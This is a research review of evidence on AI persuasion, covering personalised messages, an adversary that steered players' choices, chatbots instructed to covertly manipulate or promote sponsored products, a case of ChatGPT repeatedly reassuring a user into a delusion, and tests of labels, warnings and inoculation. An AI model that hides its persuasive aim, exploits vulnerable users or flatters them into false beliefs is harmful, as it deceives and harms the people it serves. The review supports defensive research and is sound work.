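The results probably differ partly because Tappin's team had measured how different kinds of people reacted to each message, while GPT-4 had to guess from a list of facts about the reader. A company that records how millions of users respond to its messages could collect measurements like Tappin's on a much larger scale.

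### Why personality studies look more favourable

In their review, Jones and Bergen found that tailoring messages to people's demographics tended not to help, while some studies that used psychological information found a benefit. Personality may be a better guide than demographics to what persuades people, but the two kinds of study also often measure different things.

Simchon and colleagues asked people in Britain to rate how persuasive ten political advertisements were on a five-point scale. They also measured each person's openness to experience, a personality trait that includes the desire for new experiences. For real Facebook advertisements, the rating fell by 0.07 or 0.08 with each standard deviation of mismatch between the person's openness and the advertisement's. For advertisements that ChatGPT had rewritten to suit high or low openness, it fell by 0.03. With GPT-3, an older model,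 it fell by 0.01, which wasn't statistically significant.

Simchon and colleagues estimate that going from a typical mismatch to a perfect match would persuade another 2,490 people in every 100,000. But this counts people whose rating of the advertisement crosses the middle of the scale, and someone can call an advertisement persuasive without changing their mind. They defend the measure by citing a correlation of 0.41 between such ratings and people's attitudes or intentions. The two are related, but too weakly for a rating to stand in for a changed vote. *Sensed but Not Told* (2026) treats ratings and changes of attitude as separate outcomes. It cites experiments in which changing a chatbot's emotional language or personality affected people's trust and empathy but didn't consistently change how they donated.

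Studies that compare matched messages with mismatched ones also exaggerate the benefit of matching, because a persuader who didn't match messages to people would send everyone the best generic one. In the ten-message example, each person's best message beats their worst by 6.2 points, which is twice its advantage over a generic message.

In a 2017 study, the psychologist Sandra Matz and her colleagues found that people clicked and bought more when Facebook advertisements matched their personality than when they clashed with it. Their later work used ChatGPT to write messages about exercise, the environment and charity. *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (2026) reports that that work's four studies involved 1,788 people, and that the personalised messages had significantly more influence than the others.

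Across a much larger literature, the average effect of matching a message to its audience is small. Simchon and colleagues cite a 2022 review of 702 experimental tests that found a correlation of 0.17 between matching and persuasion, which means matching explains about 3% of the variation. Even so, *Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage* (Carrella, Simchon and colleagues, 2025) reports three studies in which political advertisements that matched people's personalities still did better when they came with pop-up warnings.

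The figures people most often quote in favour of personalisation come from *On the Conversational Persuasiveness of Large Language Models* (Salvi and colleagues, 2024). Participants debated either a human or GPT-4, and some of their opponents had anonymised personal information about them. *Successive Training Stages* gives the results of the published version, which had 900 participants. GPT-4 with personal information had 81.2% higher odds of persuading its opponent than a human without it, and a success rate of 64.4%.

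Odds of 1.812 to 1 are the same as a probability of 64.4%. Both figures compare GPT-4 with human debaters, and don't mean that 64.4% of people changed their minds. The more successful persuader was an AI and also had extra information, so measuring the value of the information requires comparing GPT-4 with and without it. Hackenburg and colleagues made that kind of comparison with much larger samples and found a small gain.

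There is still little evidence on how much personalisation helps. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) found only one study in its review that explicitly used it. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of the field, argues that a persuader who can personalise has every option that others have and more, so asking whether personalisation can help isn't very useful. It's more useful to ask how large the gain is and what keeps it small.

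### Whether better AI could increase the gain

A gain of 0.43 points could mean that people respond to messages in much the same way, or that current AI is bad at predicting their responses. Better AI would help a lot only if the second explanation is right. In the ten-message example, if effects vary between people by 2 points, predictions need a correlation of only 0.14 with the actual effects to produce this gain, and perfect predictions would raise it to 3.1 points. If effects vary by only half a point, the correlation must already be 0.56, and perfect predictions would raise the gain to just 0.8 points.

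Hackenburg and Margetts cite research finding that political messages usually move different demographic groups by similar amounts, which suggests that the possible gain from knowing the person is small. But GPT-4 predicted badly in their own experiment, which suggests there was room to improve. People within a demographic group may also differ in ways that average out when researchers compare groups.

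Individual differences in which messages persuade people are hard to measure directly. To learn which of ten messages works best on someone, a researcher would need to try all ten from the same starting point, but the first message may already have changed the person's mind.

The bell curve in the example is also an assumption, and people who believe in unlimited manipulation would probably reject it. The narrow-channel argument imagines 1,000 equally common types of people, each with a different message that works best on them. If that message moves them 50 points and the other 999 move them 8, every message has an average effect of 8.04 points. An experiment with generic messages would find nothing unusual, but a persuader with perfect knowledge would move everyone by 50 points.

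Average effects can't rule out messages that are extremely powerful for particular people. The personalisation experiments give some evidence against such messages, but only if the models could have recognised one. No one has shown that these messages exist, and knowing someone can't create a weakness they don't have.

### Choosing whom to contact

Information about people is also useful for deciding whom to try to persuade. Moore, Goodman and colleagues (2026), in *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing*, asked people how much they agreed with a claim after each message from GPT-5. They divided 84 conversations into two groups by how people's answers changed. People moved by an average of about 4 points out of 100 in one group and about 44 in the other, where large early changes partly reversed later. This variation is large, but there may not really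 be two types of people, because the method divides people into groups even if they vary smoothly.

If a persuader could identify the more persuadable half of its audience in advance, it could get nearly the same total effect from about half as many conversations. This would save money without changing anyone's views more than before.

A campaign with no average effect can also still affect the people it was aimed at. *Targeted digital voter suppression efforts likely decrease voter turnout*, published in 2026, cites a large field experiment in which a social media campaign had no average effect but did affect turnout in some subgroups.

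### Steering people in simple games

In one experiment, a computer learned to predict people well enough to control many of their choices. Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020), in *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*, used a game in which players repeatedly chose between a square on the left and one on the right, and saw a happy face if they won a reward. Before each choice, the computer decided whether each square would give a reward. It tried to make players choose one square, the target, as often as possible. It had to assign exactly 25 rewards to each square over the game, so it couldn't simply assign more to the target.

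The researchers first trained a neural network to imitate human players, using earlier data from 484 people. They then trained a second program, the adversary, to steer this imitation, since training it on real people would have taken far too long. When they tested the adversary on 157 new people, they chose the target 70% of the time, compared with about 50% expected without steering.

The adversary succeeded by timing the rewards. When it expected the player to choose the target square, it put rewards there, and when it expected the player to ignore the other square, it put rewards on that one. Both squares had rewards equally often, but players saw mostly the target's, so it was reasonable for them to prefer the target.

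The adversary needed no personal data from outside the game. It combined a general model of how people learn from rewards with a record of the player's actions so far. Dezfouli and colleagues also steered people in a test of self-control and in a game about trust. In the trust game, they built one adversary to produce a fair outcome, to show that the method could also serve good ends.

This is good evidence that a computer can exploit predictable features of human choice, but the game gave it unusual advantages. The adversary controlled everything that players learned about the squares, and players had no reason to care which one they chose. It had also practised on a reasonably accurate imitation of them. Even so, it did less well against real people than against the imitation, which chose the target 76.4% of the time. Someone deciding whether to give away their savings has other sources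 of information and a strong reason to be careful.

### Simulated people and richer data

A persuader could get closer to those advantages by testing messages on a language model that imitates the target. When Moore and colleagues tested how realistic such simulations are, an ordinary language model playing the target scored 64.7 out of 100 for resemblance to a human, compared with 80 for real conversations. Giving the model a map of how the relevant beliefs are connected didn't help, but a simulation that explicitly updated a set of connected beliefs after each message scored 81.3. Another language model gave these scores, so they may not reflect every difference between people and simulations.

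The choice of simulation also affected how good a persuader appeared to be. When Moore and colleagues tested a deliberately naive persuader, the ordinary language model moved about 8 points out of 100 towards the persuader's position, while the simulation with connected beliefs moved about 7 points away from it. A persuader that practised on the ordinary model could therefore learn tactics that work on language models but fail on people.

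Richer data might make simulations of particular people more accurate. The AI persuaders in the experiments above had only short questionnaires or a paragraph about someone's views, far less than an email provider or a chatbot company may hold about a regular user. Researchers have started to use other sources. *Learning to Retrieve User History and Generate User Profiles* (2026) tries to predict what will persuade people from their past activity, and *Sensed but Not Told* studies a model that adapts to people's physiological signals without telling them. But a simulation can sound like someone and still be wrong about which argument would change their mind. To make personalisation more effective, it would have to predict how that person would react to one message compared with another.

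## How people resist, and where resistance fails

A persuader that could predict someone's reaction to each message would still have to get past that person's defences. People compare what they hear with what they already believe, judge the speaker, think of objections, resent pressure, and walk away. Each defence has different triggers, so a message that avoids one may still set off another.

### Five defences

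When a claim contradicts a firm belief, people look for what is wrong with it. Nobody who has lived in Leeds for forty years will believe that it is on the coast. But people can only test a claim this way if they have relevant beliefs, and on many subjects they have few. Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025), in *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, chose policies on which few Americans have settled views, such as paying college athletes. After people read one AI-written message, their support rose by an average of 9.74 points. A persuader can also get past this scrutiny by reporting only true facts and leaving out those that don't help their case, as in the example of the theft with twelve suspects.

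People also give less weight to a source that seems incompetent or has something to gain, but they can do this only if they know who is speaking and why. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026) reports experiments with 2,012 people in which chatbots steered shoppers towards sponsored products, and the shoppers mostly didn't notice. Hiding the source can also remove a prejudice against it. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* describes an experiment in which people were more willing to act on an AI's advice than on a lawyer's when they didn't know which was which.

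Counterarguing means thinking of objections while listening, and people do it most when they already disagree. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2026), 1,500 people in Britain talked to a chatbot promoting a policy, and those who had supported the policy least beforehand reported the most counterarguing. Thinking of objections takes knowledge and time, and Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that AI's long, rapid messages may not give people enough time. But opinions that people form without much scrutiny usually fade faster, and AI's effects didn't fade faster than those of human persuaders, which is some evidence against this suggestion.

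In 1966, the psychologist Jack Brehm set out the theory of reactance, the urge to push back against someone who seems to be restricting one's freedom to choose. A teenager with no interest in a film, for example, may want to see it once a parent forbids it. Persuaders can avoid reactance by applying pressure that the target doesn't feel. In the Google DeepMind experiments, Akbulut and colleagues found that appeals to fear and guilt were correlated with less belief change, while maligning other people and sowing doubt about the person's surroundings were correlated with more. Reactance could explain the difference, because an attack on a third party puts no obvious pressure on the listener.

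People can resist any message, however persuasive, by walking away. Simon therefore considers getting people's attention a bigger obstacle for AI than persuading them. Experiments measure this kind of resistance badly because they pay people to stay. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, for example, required at least two exchanges with the chatbot. But people have little reason to walk away from something useful. Someone who ignores every political advertisement may still consult the same chatbot each day about work, health and family.

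### The case that people are hard to fool

Sperber, Clément and colleagues (2010) argue in *Epistemic Vigilance* that people have mental mechanisms for avoiding misinformation from others, some of which assess the source and others the content. Their evolutionary argument is that if listeners believed everything, speakers would exploit them until listening did more harm than good, and people would stop listening. Human communication has survived, so listeners must be able to filter what they hear well enough to benefit on average.

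Hugo Mercier, who co-wrote the paper, develops the argument in *Not Born Yesterday* (2020). He thinks people are open to good reasons and trustworthy sources and reject most of the rest. Part of his evidence is that mass propaganda has repeatedly failed to persuade people who weren't already sympathetic. Nazi propaganda, for instance, increased hostility to Jews mainly in places where antisemitism was already strong.

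Mercier also argues that people become more stubborn, not more gullible, when a persuader wears down their ability to think, because people reject new information when they can't evaluate it. During the Korean War, Chinese captors subjected American prisoners to hunger, exhaustion and political instruction. Of the thousands who survived, only 21 refused to go home in the end.

Mercier accepts that people hold many false beliefs but argues that most of these have little effect on what they do. In 2016, for example, a rumour spread that a pizzeria in Washington was holding children captive. One believer went there with a rifle, but most did not act as if they really thought children were in danger.

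The evolutionary argument requires only that listening benefited our ancestors on average, given the speakers they actually met. So some people could still lose everything, and everyone could be vulnerable to a new kind of speaker. A villager who lied repeatedly would get a bad reputation and had limited time to talk. A chatbot can talk to millions of people separately, and they may never discuss with each other what it told them.

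If a chatbot gives someone sound evidence against a conspiracy theory and they abandon it, their defences have worked as Mercier says they should, so changing one's mind in a conversation with AI isn't necessarily a failure of vigilance. Cases in which people can't tell good information from bad are harder for him to explain. Hackenburg and colleagues cite research in which AI talked people into conspiracy beliefs as well as out of them.

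### Whether people notice false claims

The strongest evidence against Mercier comes from fact-checking what persuaders said. In their 2026 study, Hackenburg and colleagues used an automated system to extract factual claims from the conversations and check them against the web. They then compared the share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate with how strongly the target felt that the persuader had "lied or made things up". The correlation was 0.05, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one.

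This relationship is weak. If both measures follow bell curves, a person whose conversation was in the less accurate half would have about a 52% chance of being in the more suspicious half of listeners, compared with 50% if accuracy and suspicion were unrelated. The feeling of having learned a lot was also as closely associated with inaccurate claims as with accurate ones.

People are not much better at detecting human liars. In *Accuracy of Deception Judgments* (2006), a review of many experiments, Bond and DePaulo found that people correctly distinguished lies from truths 54% of the time. Mercier responds that people normally detect lies by considering whether a claim is plausible, whether the speaker has a reason to mislead them, and whether the speaker has been right before, rather than by watching the speaker. But the speaker's motives and record are little help in a first conversation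 with a stranger about policy, and a wrong statistic about housing can be as plausible as a correct one.

The result may not hold for every lie. These persuaders wanted to be believed, so they had no reason to say anything absurd, which people might have noticed. A wrong belief about policy also does the listener almost no harm, and people might check claims more carefully before spending their savings. Still, because people's suspicions barely track the actual share of false claims, lying could take a persuader past the limit for a perfect reasoner.

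### Whether some groups resist better

Hackenburg and colleagues divided their participants in 14 ways, by demographic, political and psychological traits, which gave 49 overlapping subgroups. AI was significantly more persuasive than humans in 45 of them. In the other four, the evidence wasn't strong enough to rule out chance, but AI may still have had a lead. The study doesn't show that AI's lead disappears in any group, as it might if education, knowledge or a suspicious temperament protected people from AI.

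Only two of the 14 traits made a significant difference to AI's lead after the researchers corrected for the number of tests. One was how much people already agreed, though this partly reflects how much room they had left to move on the scale. The other was how much they knew about the issue. AI's lead was 7.0 points among people who knew less and 5.4 among people who knew more.

The lead is AI's effect minus the human persuaders' effect, so it doesn't show that knowledge gives people little protection against AI. The same lead can come from very different levels of susceptibility, as these invented figures illustrate.

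| Group | Effect of AI | Effect of humans | AI's lead |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| People who know less | 14.0 | 7.0 | 7.0 |
| People who know more, if knowledge protects them a little | 12.4 | 7.0 | 5.4 |
| People who know more, if it protects them a lot | 6.0 | 0.6 | 5.4 |
| People who know more, if it makes them easier to move | 16.0 | 10.6 | 5.4 |

The subgroup results are therefore good evidence that AI's advantage is widespread, but only weak evidence about who is hard to persuade. To identify those people, researchers have to compare each group's response to AI with that of its own control group. All the participants had also chosen to take online surveys, and Hackenburg and colleagues note that people who would refuse such conversations with AI may respond differently.

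### Labels, warnings and inoculation

Many proposals for protecting people start with telling them they are dealing with AI. Since 2 August 2026, the European Union's AI Act has required companies to make sure people know when they are talking to a chatbot. Earlier studies gave some reason to expect that disclosure would reduce persuasion. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* cites one in which people judged the same arguments less persuasive when a label attributed them to AI rather than to humans.

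When researchers measured opinions instead of impressions, the effect of labeling messages as AI-written mostly disappeared. Gallegos and colleagues showed 1,601 Americans the same messages, telling some that an expert AI had written them, some that a human policy expert had, and others nothing about the author. Of those given the AI label, 94.6% believed it, but their opinions moved about as far as those of people given no label, with an estimated difference of 0.11 points that was not statistically significant. Older people, however, reacted worse to the AI label than to the human one. Gallegos and colleagues suggest that the source may matter little for messages built on logic and evidence, because readers find them credible whoever wrote them.

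Rauchfleisch and Jungherr also found that labelling a chatbot as AI made little difference in live conversation. The chatbot shifted people's views by 12.6 points without the label and 13.1 with it. Nearly everyone in both groups already knew they were talking to AI, so they learned nothing new from the label. A third group saw the label along with the chatbot's instructions, including the position it would argue for and the order to conceal its aim. Their views shifted by only 6.3 points.

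Disclosing the instructions gives people some of the protection that the judge had in the prosecutor example. People who saw the instructions counterargued more and found the conversation more manipulative. They weren't significantly angrier, so scrutiny seems to explain the protection better than reactance does. They also didn't leave early, and they wrote slightly more messages than the control group.

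Even a general warning can help people resist AI persuasion. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, Orchinik and Rand (2026) warned some people before a conversation with an AI that language models can be instructed to persuade and may present information selectively. Across two experiments with 3,208 Americans, warnings reduced the change in people's views by 48.1% (95% confidence interval 36.8% to 59.5%). Also telling people which side the AI would argue for made no significant difference.

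The interval understates how uncertain that percentage is. When Orchinik and Rand pooled the results in points, warnings reduced the change by 2.1, compared with an average change of 8.4 without a warning, which is closer to a quarter than a half. The two methods weight the issues differently, and people changed their views much more on some issues than on others. But the AI argued against most people's starting position, and people who give an extreme answer often give a milder one the second time anyway. A warning can't prevent that part of the change, so warnings may have blocked a larger share of the real persuasion than either figure implies.

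The largest reduction came from warnings during the conversation. In *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026), Smith, Eslami and colleagues had 488 Americans ask a chatbot for advice while it secretly tried to give them a harmful belief. Its instructions were to back off when they resisted and to stop using any tactic after three attempts. For half the participants, the screen began to flag manipulative replies after the third one, naming the tactic and the hidden aim. Participants who saw the flags moved 3.3 points towards the harmful belief, compared with 15.3 points for those who didn't.

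The changes varied widely around this average, with a standard deviation of 23 points even with the flags. If they followed a bell curve, about 5% of the people who saw flags moved more than 40 points towards the harmful belief, compared with 16% of those who didn't. Some of this variation comes from people using the scale inconsistently.

The flags also came from the chatbot's own plan for each reply, an advantage real flags would lack. When Smith and colleagues tried to detect manipulation from the text alone, an AI classifier's agreement with human judges was barely better than chance, and the two human judges agreed only moderately with each other. A persuader that wanted to succeed wouldn't reveal its plan, which is why Rauchfleisch and Jungherr want disclosures of intent to be binding and open to audit.

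Warnings about personal targeting have done worse. Carrella and colleagues tested pop-ups warning people that an advertisement's style seemed tailored to appeal to them. Each of the three studies had at least a 94% chance of detecting a 5% fall in persuasiveness, and none found a meaningful one. People already know that advertisements are meant to persuade them, and may not object to one that suits their taste. The studies also relied on people's own ratings of the advertisements, which can change differently from their opinions. In *Sensed but Not Told*, people rated a chatbot as less persuasive after learning that it had been adapting to their bodily signals, but the direction of their attitudes didn't change. Because the disclosure always came halfway through, the drop in ratings might have had another cause.

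Inoculation prepares people further in advance, by having them practise answering a weakened version of an argument before they meet the full one. The psychologist William McGuire developed the idea in 1961 by analogy with vaccines. Smith and colleagues cite a 2010 review by Banas and Rains, which put the average benefit of inoculation and of warnings at about 0.35 to 0.43 standard deviations, so a typical treated person resists better than roughly 65% of untreated people. According to *From Diagnosis to Inoculation* (2026), the same review found that protection extends to arguments the treatment didn't cover. This matters because AI can keep producing new arguments.

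Teaching people to spot manipulation may not be enough to make them resist it. The training in *Boosting people's ability to detect microtargeted advertising* helped people recognise advertisements aimed at their personality, but as Carrella and colleagues point out, the study didn't test whether the training made those advertisements less persuasive.

A defence that makes people discount all claims equally makes them harder to manipulate but also harder to inform. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's chatbot argued from facts and evidence, so someone who discounts everything it said loses true information along with the false. Orchinik and Rand found no significant fall in people's general trust in AI, which is encouraging, but they leave to future work whether warnings also weaken helpful persuasion.

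### People who are unusually vulnerable

Averages are a poor guide to what happens to the people whom manipulation harms most. Suppose that one person in 1,000 would move 80 points after talking to a chatbot, and nobody else would move at all. The average effect would be 0.08 points. With the spread of 20 points used in the town-centre example, an experiment would need nearly a million people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that effect. An experiment with 1,000 people would have about a one in three chance of including none of the people who would move. But if the chatbot had 100 million users, 100,000 of them would move 80 points.

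People seem to vary in how readily messages persuade them. Stafford's *Our intuitions about political advertising are poor* reanalyzes data on political advertisements and finds that individuals differed hugely in how persuasive they rated the ads. This difference could partly reflect a habit of giving high or low scores. It also doesn't identify a fixed group of gullible people, because vulnerability can depend on the situation.

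Among Americans who report a fraud to the Federal Trade Commission, people in their twenties are more likely than people in their seventies to say they lost money, but older victims typically lose more. Many victims therefore don't fit the stereotype of the confused pensioner. Fraudsters can also deceive people who check their claims, by supplying false evidence. In a common investment fraud, the victim sees a growing balance on a website and successfully withdraws a small amount. This check makes the victim more confident, and they lose the larger deposit they make next. An urgent deadline or a demand for secrecy keeps them from asking someone who might recognise the scheme.

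Something similar can happen without a fraudster. *Chatbots Can Go Into a Delusional Spiral* (New York Times, 2025) describes Allan Brooks, a Canadian with no history of mental illness who came to believe he had made a revolutionary mathematical discovery while talking to ChatGPT for about 300 hours over three weeks. His doubts didn't protect him because he kept taking them to ChatGPT. He asked it more than 50 times whether the discovery was real, and it kept reassuring him. His belief collapsed when he finally asked a different chatbot, Google's Gemini, which told him the discovery was very unlikely to be real.

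A case like this can't show how often chatbots cause delusions. OpenAI (2025) estimated in *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* that 0.07% of people who used ChatGPT in a given week showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, which would be about 560,000 of the 800 million weekly users it then reported. Some of them would have been ill anyway, and the estimate has no comparison group of similar people who didn't use a chatbot. But the estimate does show that a system can reach very large numbers of people in a fragile state, few of whom would take part in a survey experiment about housing policy.

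Such cases are evidence that some people lack a strong defence against some false beliefs. They are much weaker evidence that a persuader could choose the belief, because ChatGPT elaborated an idea that grew out of Brooks's own questions, and nobody was trying to lead him to it. Making a particular person believe a particular thing is harder than having some people come to believe something strange.

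### What kind of obstacle resistance is

The resistance that researchers measure changes with circumstances, which suggests it isn't a fixed limit. The same chatbot was half as persuasive when people could read its instructions. It should also be possible to lower resistance, and a persuader that hides its aim, stays plausible and avoids obvious pressure should meet less of it.

Resistance often protects people by making them expensive to persuade. In *Why Do Nigerian Scammers Say They Are from Nigeria?* (2012), Microsoft researcher Herley explains why some fraudsters send implausible emails. Each reply takes time to handle, so they want only the most credulous people to answer. Suppose that talking to someone who replies costs a fraudster £20 and that each victim pays £2,000. The fraud is profitable only if more than 1 in 100 people who reply end up paying. If AI cuts the cost of each conversation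 to 10p, that threshold falls to 1 in 20,000. The fraudster can then afford to write plausible emails and spend weeks on people who will probably walk away. Many people who were not worth pursuing before become targets, even though they are no more gullible.

People can adapt as well. They hear about a fraud from friends, recognise it the next time, or ask a second source, as Brooks eventually did. A warning that halves the effect of a conversation is worth the minute it takes to read. But Rauchfleisch and Jungherr caution that the benefit may wear off as people get used to seeing the disclosure, and persuaders can drop the tactics that people have learned to recognise. Neither side has a guaranteed advantage, because the persuader can test new messages on thousands of people at once, but the target needs only one reliable source that the persuader doesn't control.

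Present evidence suggests that resistance makes persuasion harder and that people adapt how they resist, but no experiment has found a level of resistance that a better persuader couldn't overcome. Refusing to listen comes closest to an absolute barrier, but it works only as long as the person keeps refusing. However, none of these experiments tested whether people would resist being persuaded to do something they would find terrible.

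## Which actions people can and cannot be talked into

Experiments with chatbots test only small acts, such as signing a petition or risking a £1 bonus, for ethical reasons. The evidence on extreme acts, such as hurting a relative, comes from history and from older experiments in which one person told another what to do.

### Small commitments

After measuring people's beliefs, Akbulut and colleagues gave them two chances to act. People in the policy studies could sign an anonymous petition and donate part of their bonus (£3 in Britain) to a campaign group. In the finance studies, they could ask to talk to a financial adviser and put a further bonus (£1 in Britain) into the investments they had chosen. In the health studies, they could ask to talk to a health adviser and spend some of their bonus on a few days' supply of a food supplement. Participants learned only at the end that none of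 the groups or products was real.

The table compares people who read one-sided information cards with people who talked to Gemini when it was instructed to manipulate them. "Changed their view" covers people who crossed the midpoint of the scale to the side the message favoured, and people who didn't start out opposed but moved at least half the remaining distance to that end.

| Topic | Outcome | Read cards | Talked to AI |
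| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Policy | Changed their view | 40% | 53% |
| Policy | Signed the petition | 34% | 40% |
| Policy | Donated | 12% | 15% |
| Finance | Changed their view | 25% | 56% |
| Finance | Asked for an adviser | 17% | 20% |
| Finance | Invested the bonus | 52% | 62% |
| Health | Changed their view | 52% | 57% |
| Health | Asked for an adviser | 20% | 21% |
| Health | Paid for the supplement | 10% | 11% |

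The AI affected beliefs more than actions. On finance, it added 31 percentage points to the share of people who changed their view and 10 to the share who invested. Signing and investing were the only actions for which the difference was too large to put down to chance. Signatures counted only if they supported the AI's side, so some of the increase in signing was probably because more people ended up agreeing with it.

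The weak results on health may be due more to the experiment than to people's caution. Participants found Gemini more repetitive and less knowledgeable on health than on other topics, and Akbulut and colleagues suspect that its safety training held it back. The health cards, which included invented reviews from other users, were also unusually persuasive.

Instructions to manipulate made little difference to what people did. When Gemini had only a covert goal and no instruction to manipulate, the share of people who took each action was within about 2.5 points of the share in the table, although its replies on policy contained manipulative cues less than a third as often. The cue counts are rough because they come from another language model, which judged 95% of clear examples correctly but only 57% of a deliberately difficult set.

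On policy and health, people in India were more likely than people in Britain and the United States to sign, donate, buy or ask for advice, even though fewer of them became more convinced of a view they already leaned towards. These comparisons include people who only read cards, so some of the difference may come from how readily people in each country agree to any request.

### Steering a choice people are already making

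People are much easier to steer when they already want something and have no strong preference between the options. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, people who often read e-books each chose a free one from a real catalogue. The researchers picked a fifth of the books at random and promoted them in different ways, so someone choosing blindly would pick a promoted book about 20% of the time.

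| How the shop promoted the books | Share choosing a promoted book |
| --- | --- |
| Placed them near the top of search results | 22.4% |
| Had a chatbot list them first, with neutral descriptions | 26.8% |
| Told the chatbot to persuade people to choose them | 61.2% |
| Did the same, but with "Sponsored" labels and a warning | 55.5% |
| Told the chatbot to persuade people without being noticed | 40.7% |

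A good position in the list made little difference, but a chatbot that argued for particular books more than doubled their share. The labels and warning had no significant effect. When the chatbot hid its persuasion, its gain over neutral descriptions shrank by about 60%, which suggests that a persuader sometimes has to choose between persuading strongly and staying hidden.

The researchers then offered everyone a dollar in place of the book. Most people took it, and between 30% and 39% of each group kept their book, with no significant differences between groups. The researchers take this as a sign of real conviction, since people whom the chatbot had merely worn down should have been more willing to take the money. That is a fair reading, but the chatbot only changed which book people picked and did not make them value a book any more than they otherwise would have.

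When people learned which books the shop had promoted, the share who kept theirs fell by about 5 percentage points in the groups that had used a persuasive chatbot, or roughly one in seven of those who had kept it. Most people stood by a choice that someone else had largely made for them. Many ordinary decisions, such as which hotel to book or which article to read first, are similar. A company that steers millions of them could gain a great deal without persuading anyone to do something they would mind doing.

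### Getting people to act on their politics

Signing a real petition with a name and an email address requires a little more of people. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, had 14,779 people in Britain talk to an AI for about seven minutes. The AI tried to get them to sign petitions on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and the treatment of pigs. The conversation raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in another, compared with a neutral chat.

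The AI had less effect on acts that required money or effort. In the first experiment, it got people to give the cause an average of 8p more from their bonus. People could also click a screen up to 100 times to raise 3p per click, and the AI got them to make 2.3 extra clicks, worth about 7p. The effect on clicks was no longer significant when the researchers left out the petition on child poverty. But Hackenburg and colleagues found a much larger effect on donations in the separate contest with human experts, so the amount an AI can raise depends on the request.

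The methods that changed opinions most weren't the ones that produced the most signatures. The correlation between the two effects was 0.05 across 15 combinations of AI model and instructions, and 0.18 across eight persuasion strategies. With so few data points, these estimates are imprecise. Their 95% confidence intervals run from about −0.5 to 0.5 and from about −0.6 to 0.8, respectively, so a fairly strong relationship could still exist.

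Other results from the same experiments are stronger evidence that opinion and action respond to different things. Giving people facts about the issue was among the best ways to change their opinions, but it was the worst of the eight ways to get them to sign the petition. Helping them plan when and how they would sign did little to inform them, but it got more of them to sign than giving them facts did. The AI also changed opinions mainly among people who hadn't supported the petition, while it increased signing mainly among people who had.

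This last finding limits what the experiments can show about manipulation. Most of the extra signatures came from people who already agreed with the cause and needed prompting. Hackenburg and colleagues describe the acts as relatively undemanding, and nobody in the study had to do anything they thought was wrong. The AI experiments therefore did not test the kind of acts people have in mind when they ask whether manipulation has a limit.

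### What people have done for other people

In the early 1960s, the psychologist Stanley Milgram told volunteers at Yale that they were helping to study how punishment affects learning. They had to give another man an electric shock each time he made a mistake in a memory test, and each shock was stronger than the last. The man was an actor and the shocks were fake. In the best-known versions, about 65% of volunteers continued to the maximum of 450 volts, even though they could hear him protest and then fall silent.

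Critics doubt that Milgram's experiments show blind obedience. Gina Perry, who went through the archive, found that the experimenter often departed from his script and pressed people harder than the published account suggests. She and her colleagues also found that volunteers who believed the shocks were real were more likely to stop. Alexander Haslam and Stephen Reicher argue that people continued because they thought they were serving science. In Jerry Burger's partial replication, everyone refused to continue after being told that they had no choice and must go on, the instruction that sounded most like an order.

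Many volunteers may also have trusted Yale not to let anyone be seriously harmed. If so, Milgram showed that people will do something that looks terrible when an authority they trust assures them it is acceptable. That is still worrying, because a persuader could try to gain the same trust.

In the version closest to talking with a chatbot, the experimenter left the room and gave his instructions by telephone. Only about a fifth of volunteers went up to the maximum shock, and some gave weaker shocks than they reported. But some people do obey harmful instructions given by telephone. From 1992 to 2004, a caller posing as a police officer rang American restaurants and shops and told managers to strip-search employees. About 70 cases were reported, some involving serious sexual abuse. Nobody knows how many managers hung up, so we can't tell from these cases how common such obedience is.

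Records of religious recruitment are more useful because they sometimes include the people who said no. In the 1970s, many people believed the Unification Church, or "Moonies", could brainwash almost anyone who came to its workshops. The sociologist Eileen Barker followed about 1,000 people who attended its London-area workshops in 1979. Roughly nine in ten didn't join, and at most one in twenty were members two years later.

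The people who attended had already accepted an invitation that most strangers would decline, so the church would probably have recruited an even smaller share of the public. But members often gave up their jobs and homes, a far larger change than any AI experiment has measured. Barker's figures suggest that ordinary human persuasion can produce drastic changes in a small minority. We can't tell from them how many more people a better recruiter would have won over.

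A 1965 experiment by Martin Orne and Frederick Evans found no sign that hypnosis made people do things they would otherwise have refused to do. They told six hypnotised people to pick up a venomous snake and throw acid at an assistant, with hidden precautions to keep everyone safe. Five did both, as did all six people in a comparison group who were only pretending to be hypnotised. Participants said afterwards that they had assumed the researchers would protect everyone. With such small groups, the experiment could have missed a modest effect.

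In all these cases, what people thought they were doing matters as much as what they did. In 2017, two women killed Kim Jong-nam, the half-brother of North Korea's leader, by smearing a nerve agent on his face at an airport in Malaysia. Both said they thought it was a prank for a video. If that is true, nobody had to persuade them to kill. Similarly, a person who would never knowingly poison a child might give the child a harmful medicine if a trusted adviser said it was safe. So even if there are things people will never knowingly do, a liar can still trick them into doing them.

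### How high the scale goes

Caplan thinks that no ten words could make him kill himself, because "words don't work that way". He is probably right about himself, but his example combines a very short message, a person with no wish to die and an extreme act. It doesn't show what happens when any of these changes. In 2017, a Massachusetts court convicted Michelle Carter of involuntary manslaughter for pressing her boyfriend to kill himself. He had a history of depression and had attempted suicide before, and she had sent him many messages. Words can contribute to a suicide when someone is already vulnerable, but the case doesn't suggest that they could have the same effect on everyone.

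There is a wide range between Caplan's example and the persuasion that experiments measure. One scale used in the debate about advanced AI has five levels, the lowest being a persuader who is worse than an ordinary person. AI has already risen above this level in text conversations about policy. It might not have, since people know it is a machine and can close the window without hurting anyone's feelings.

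An AI learns from far more examples of persuasion than an ordinary persuasive person, such as a good car salesman, could study. But a salesman can offer a test drive or a discount, and much everyday influence depends on giving people something they want. A chatbot with no money, body or social standing has less to offer, though many people value good advice highly.

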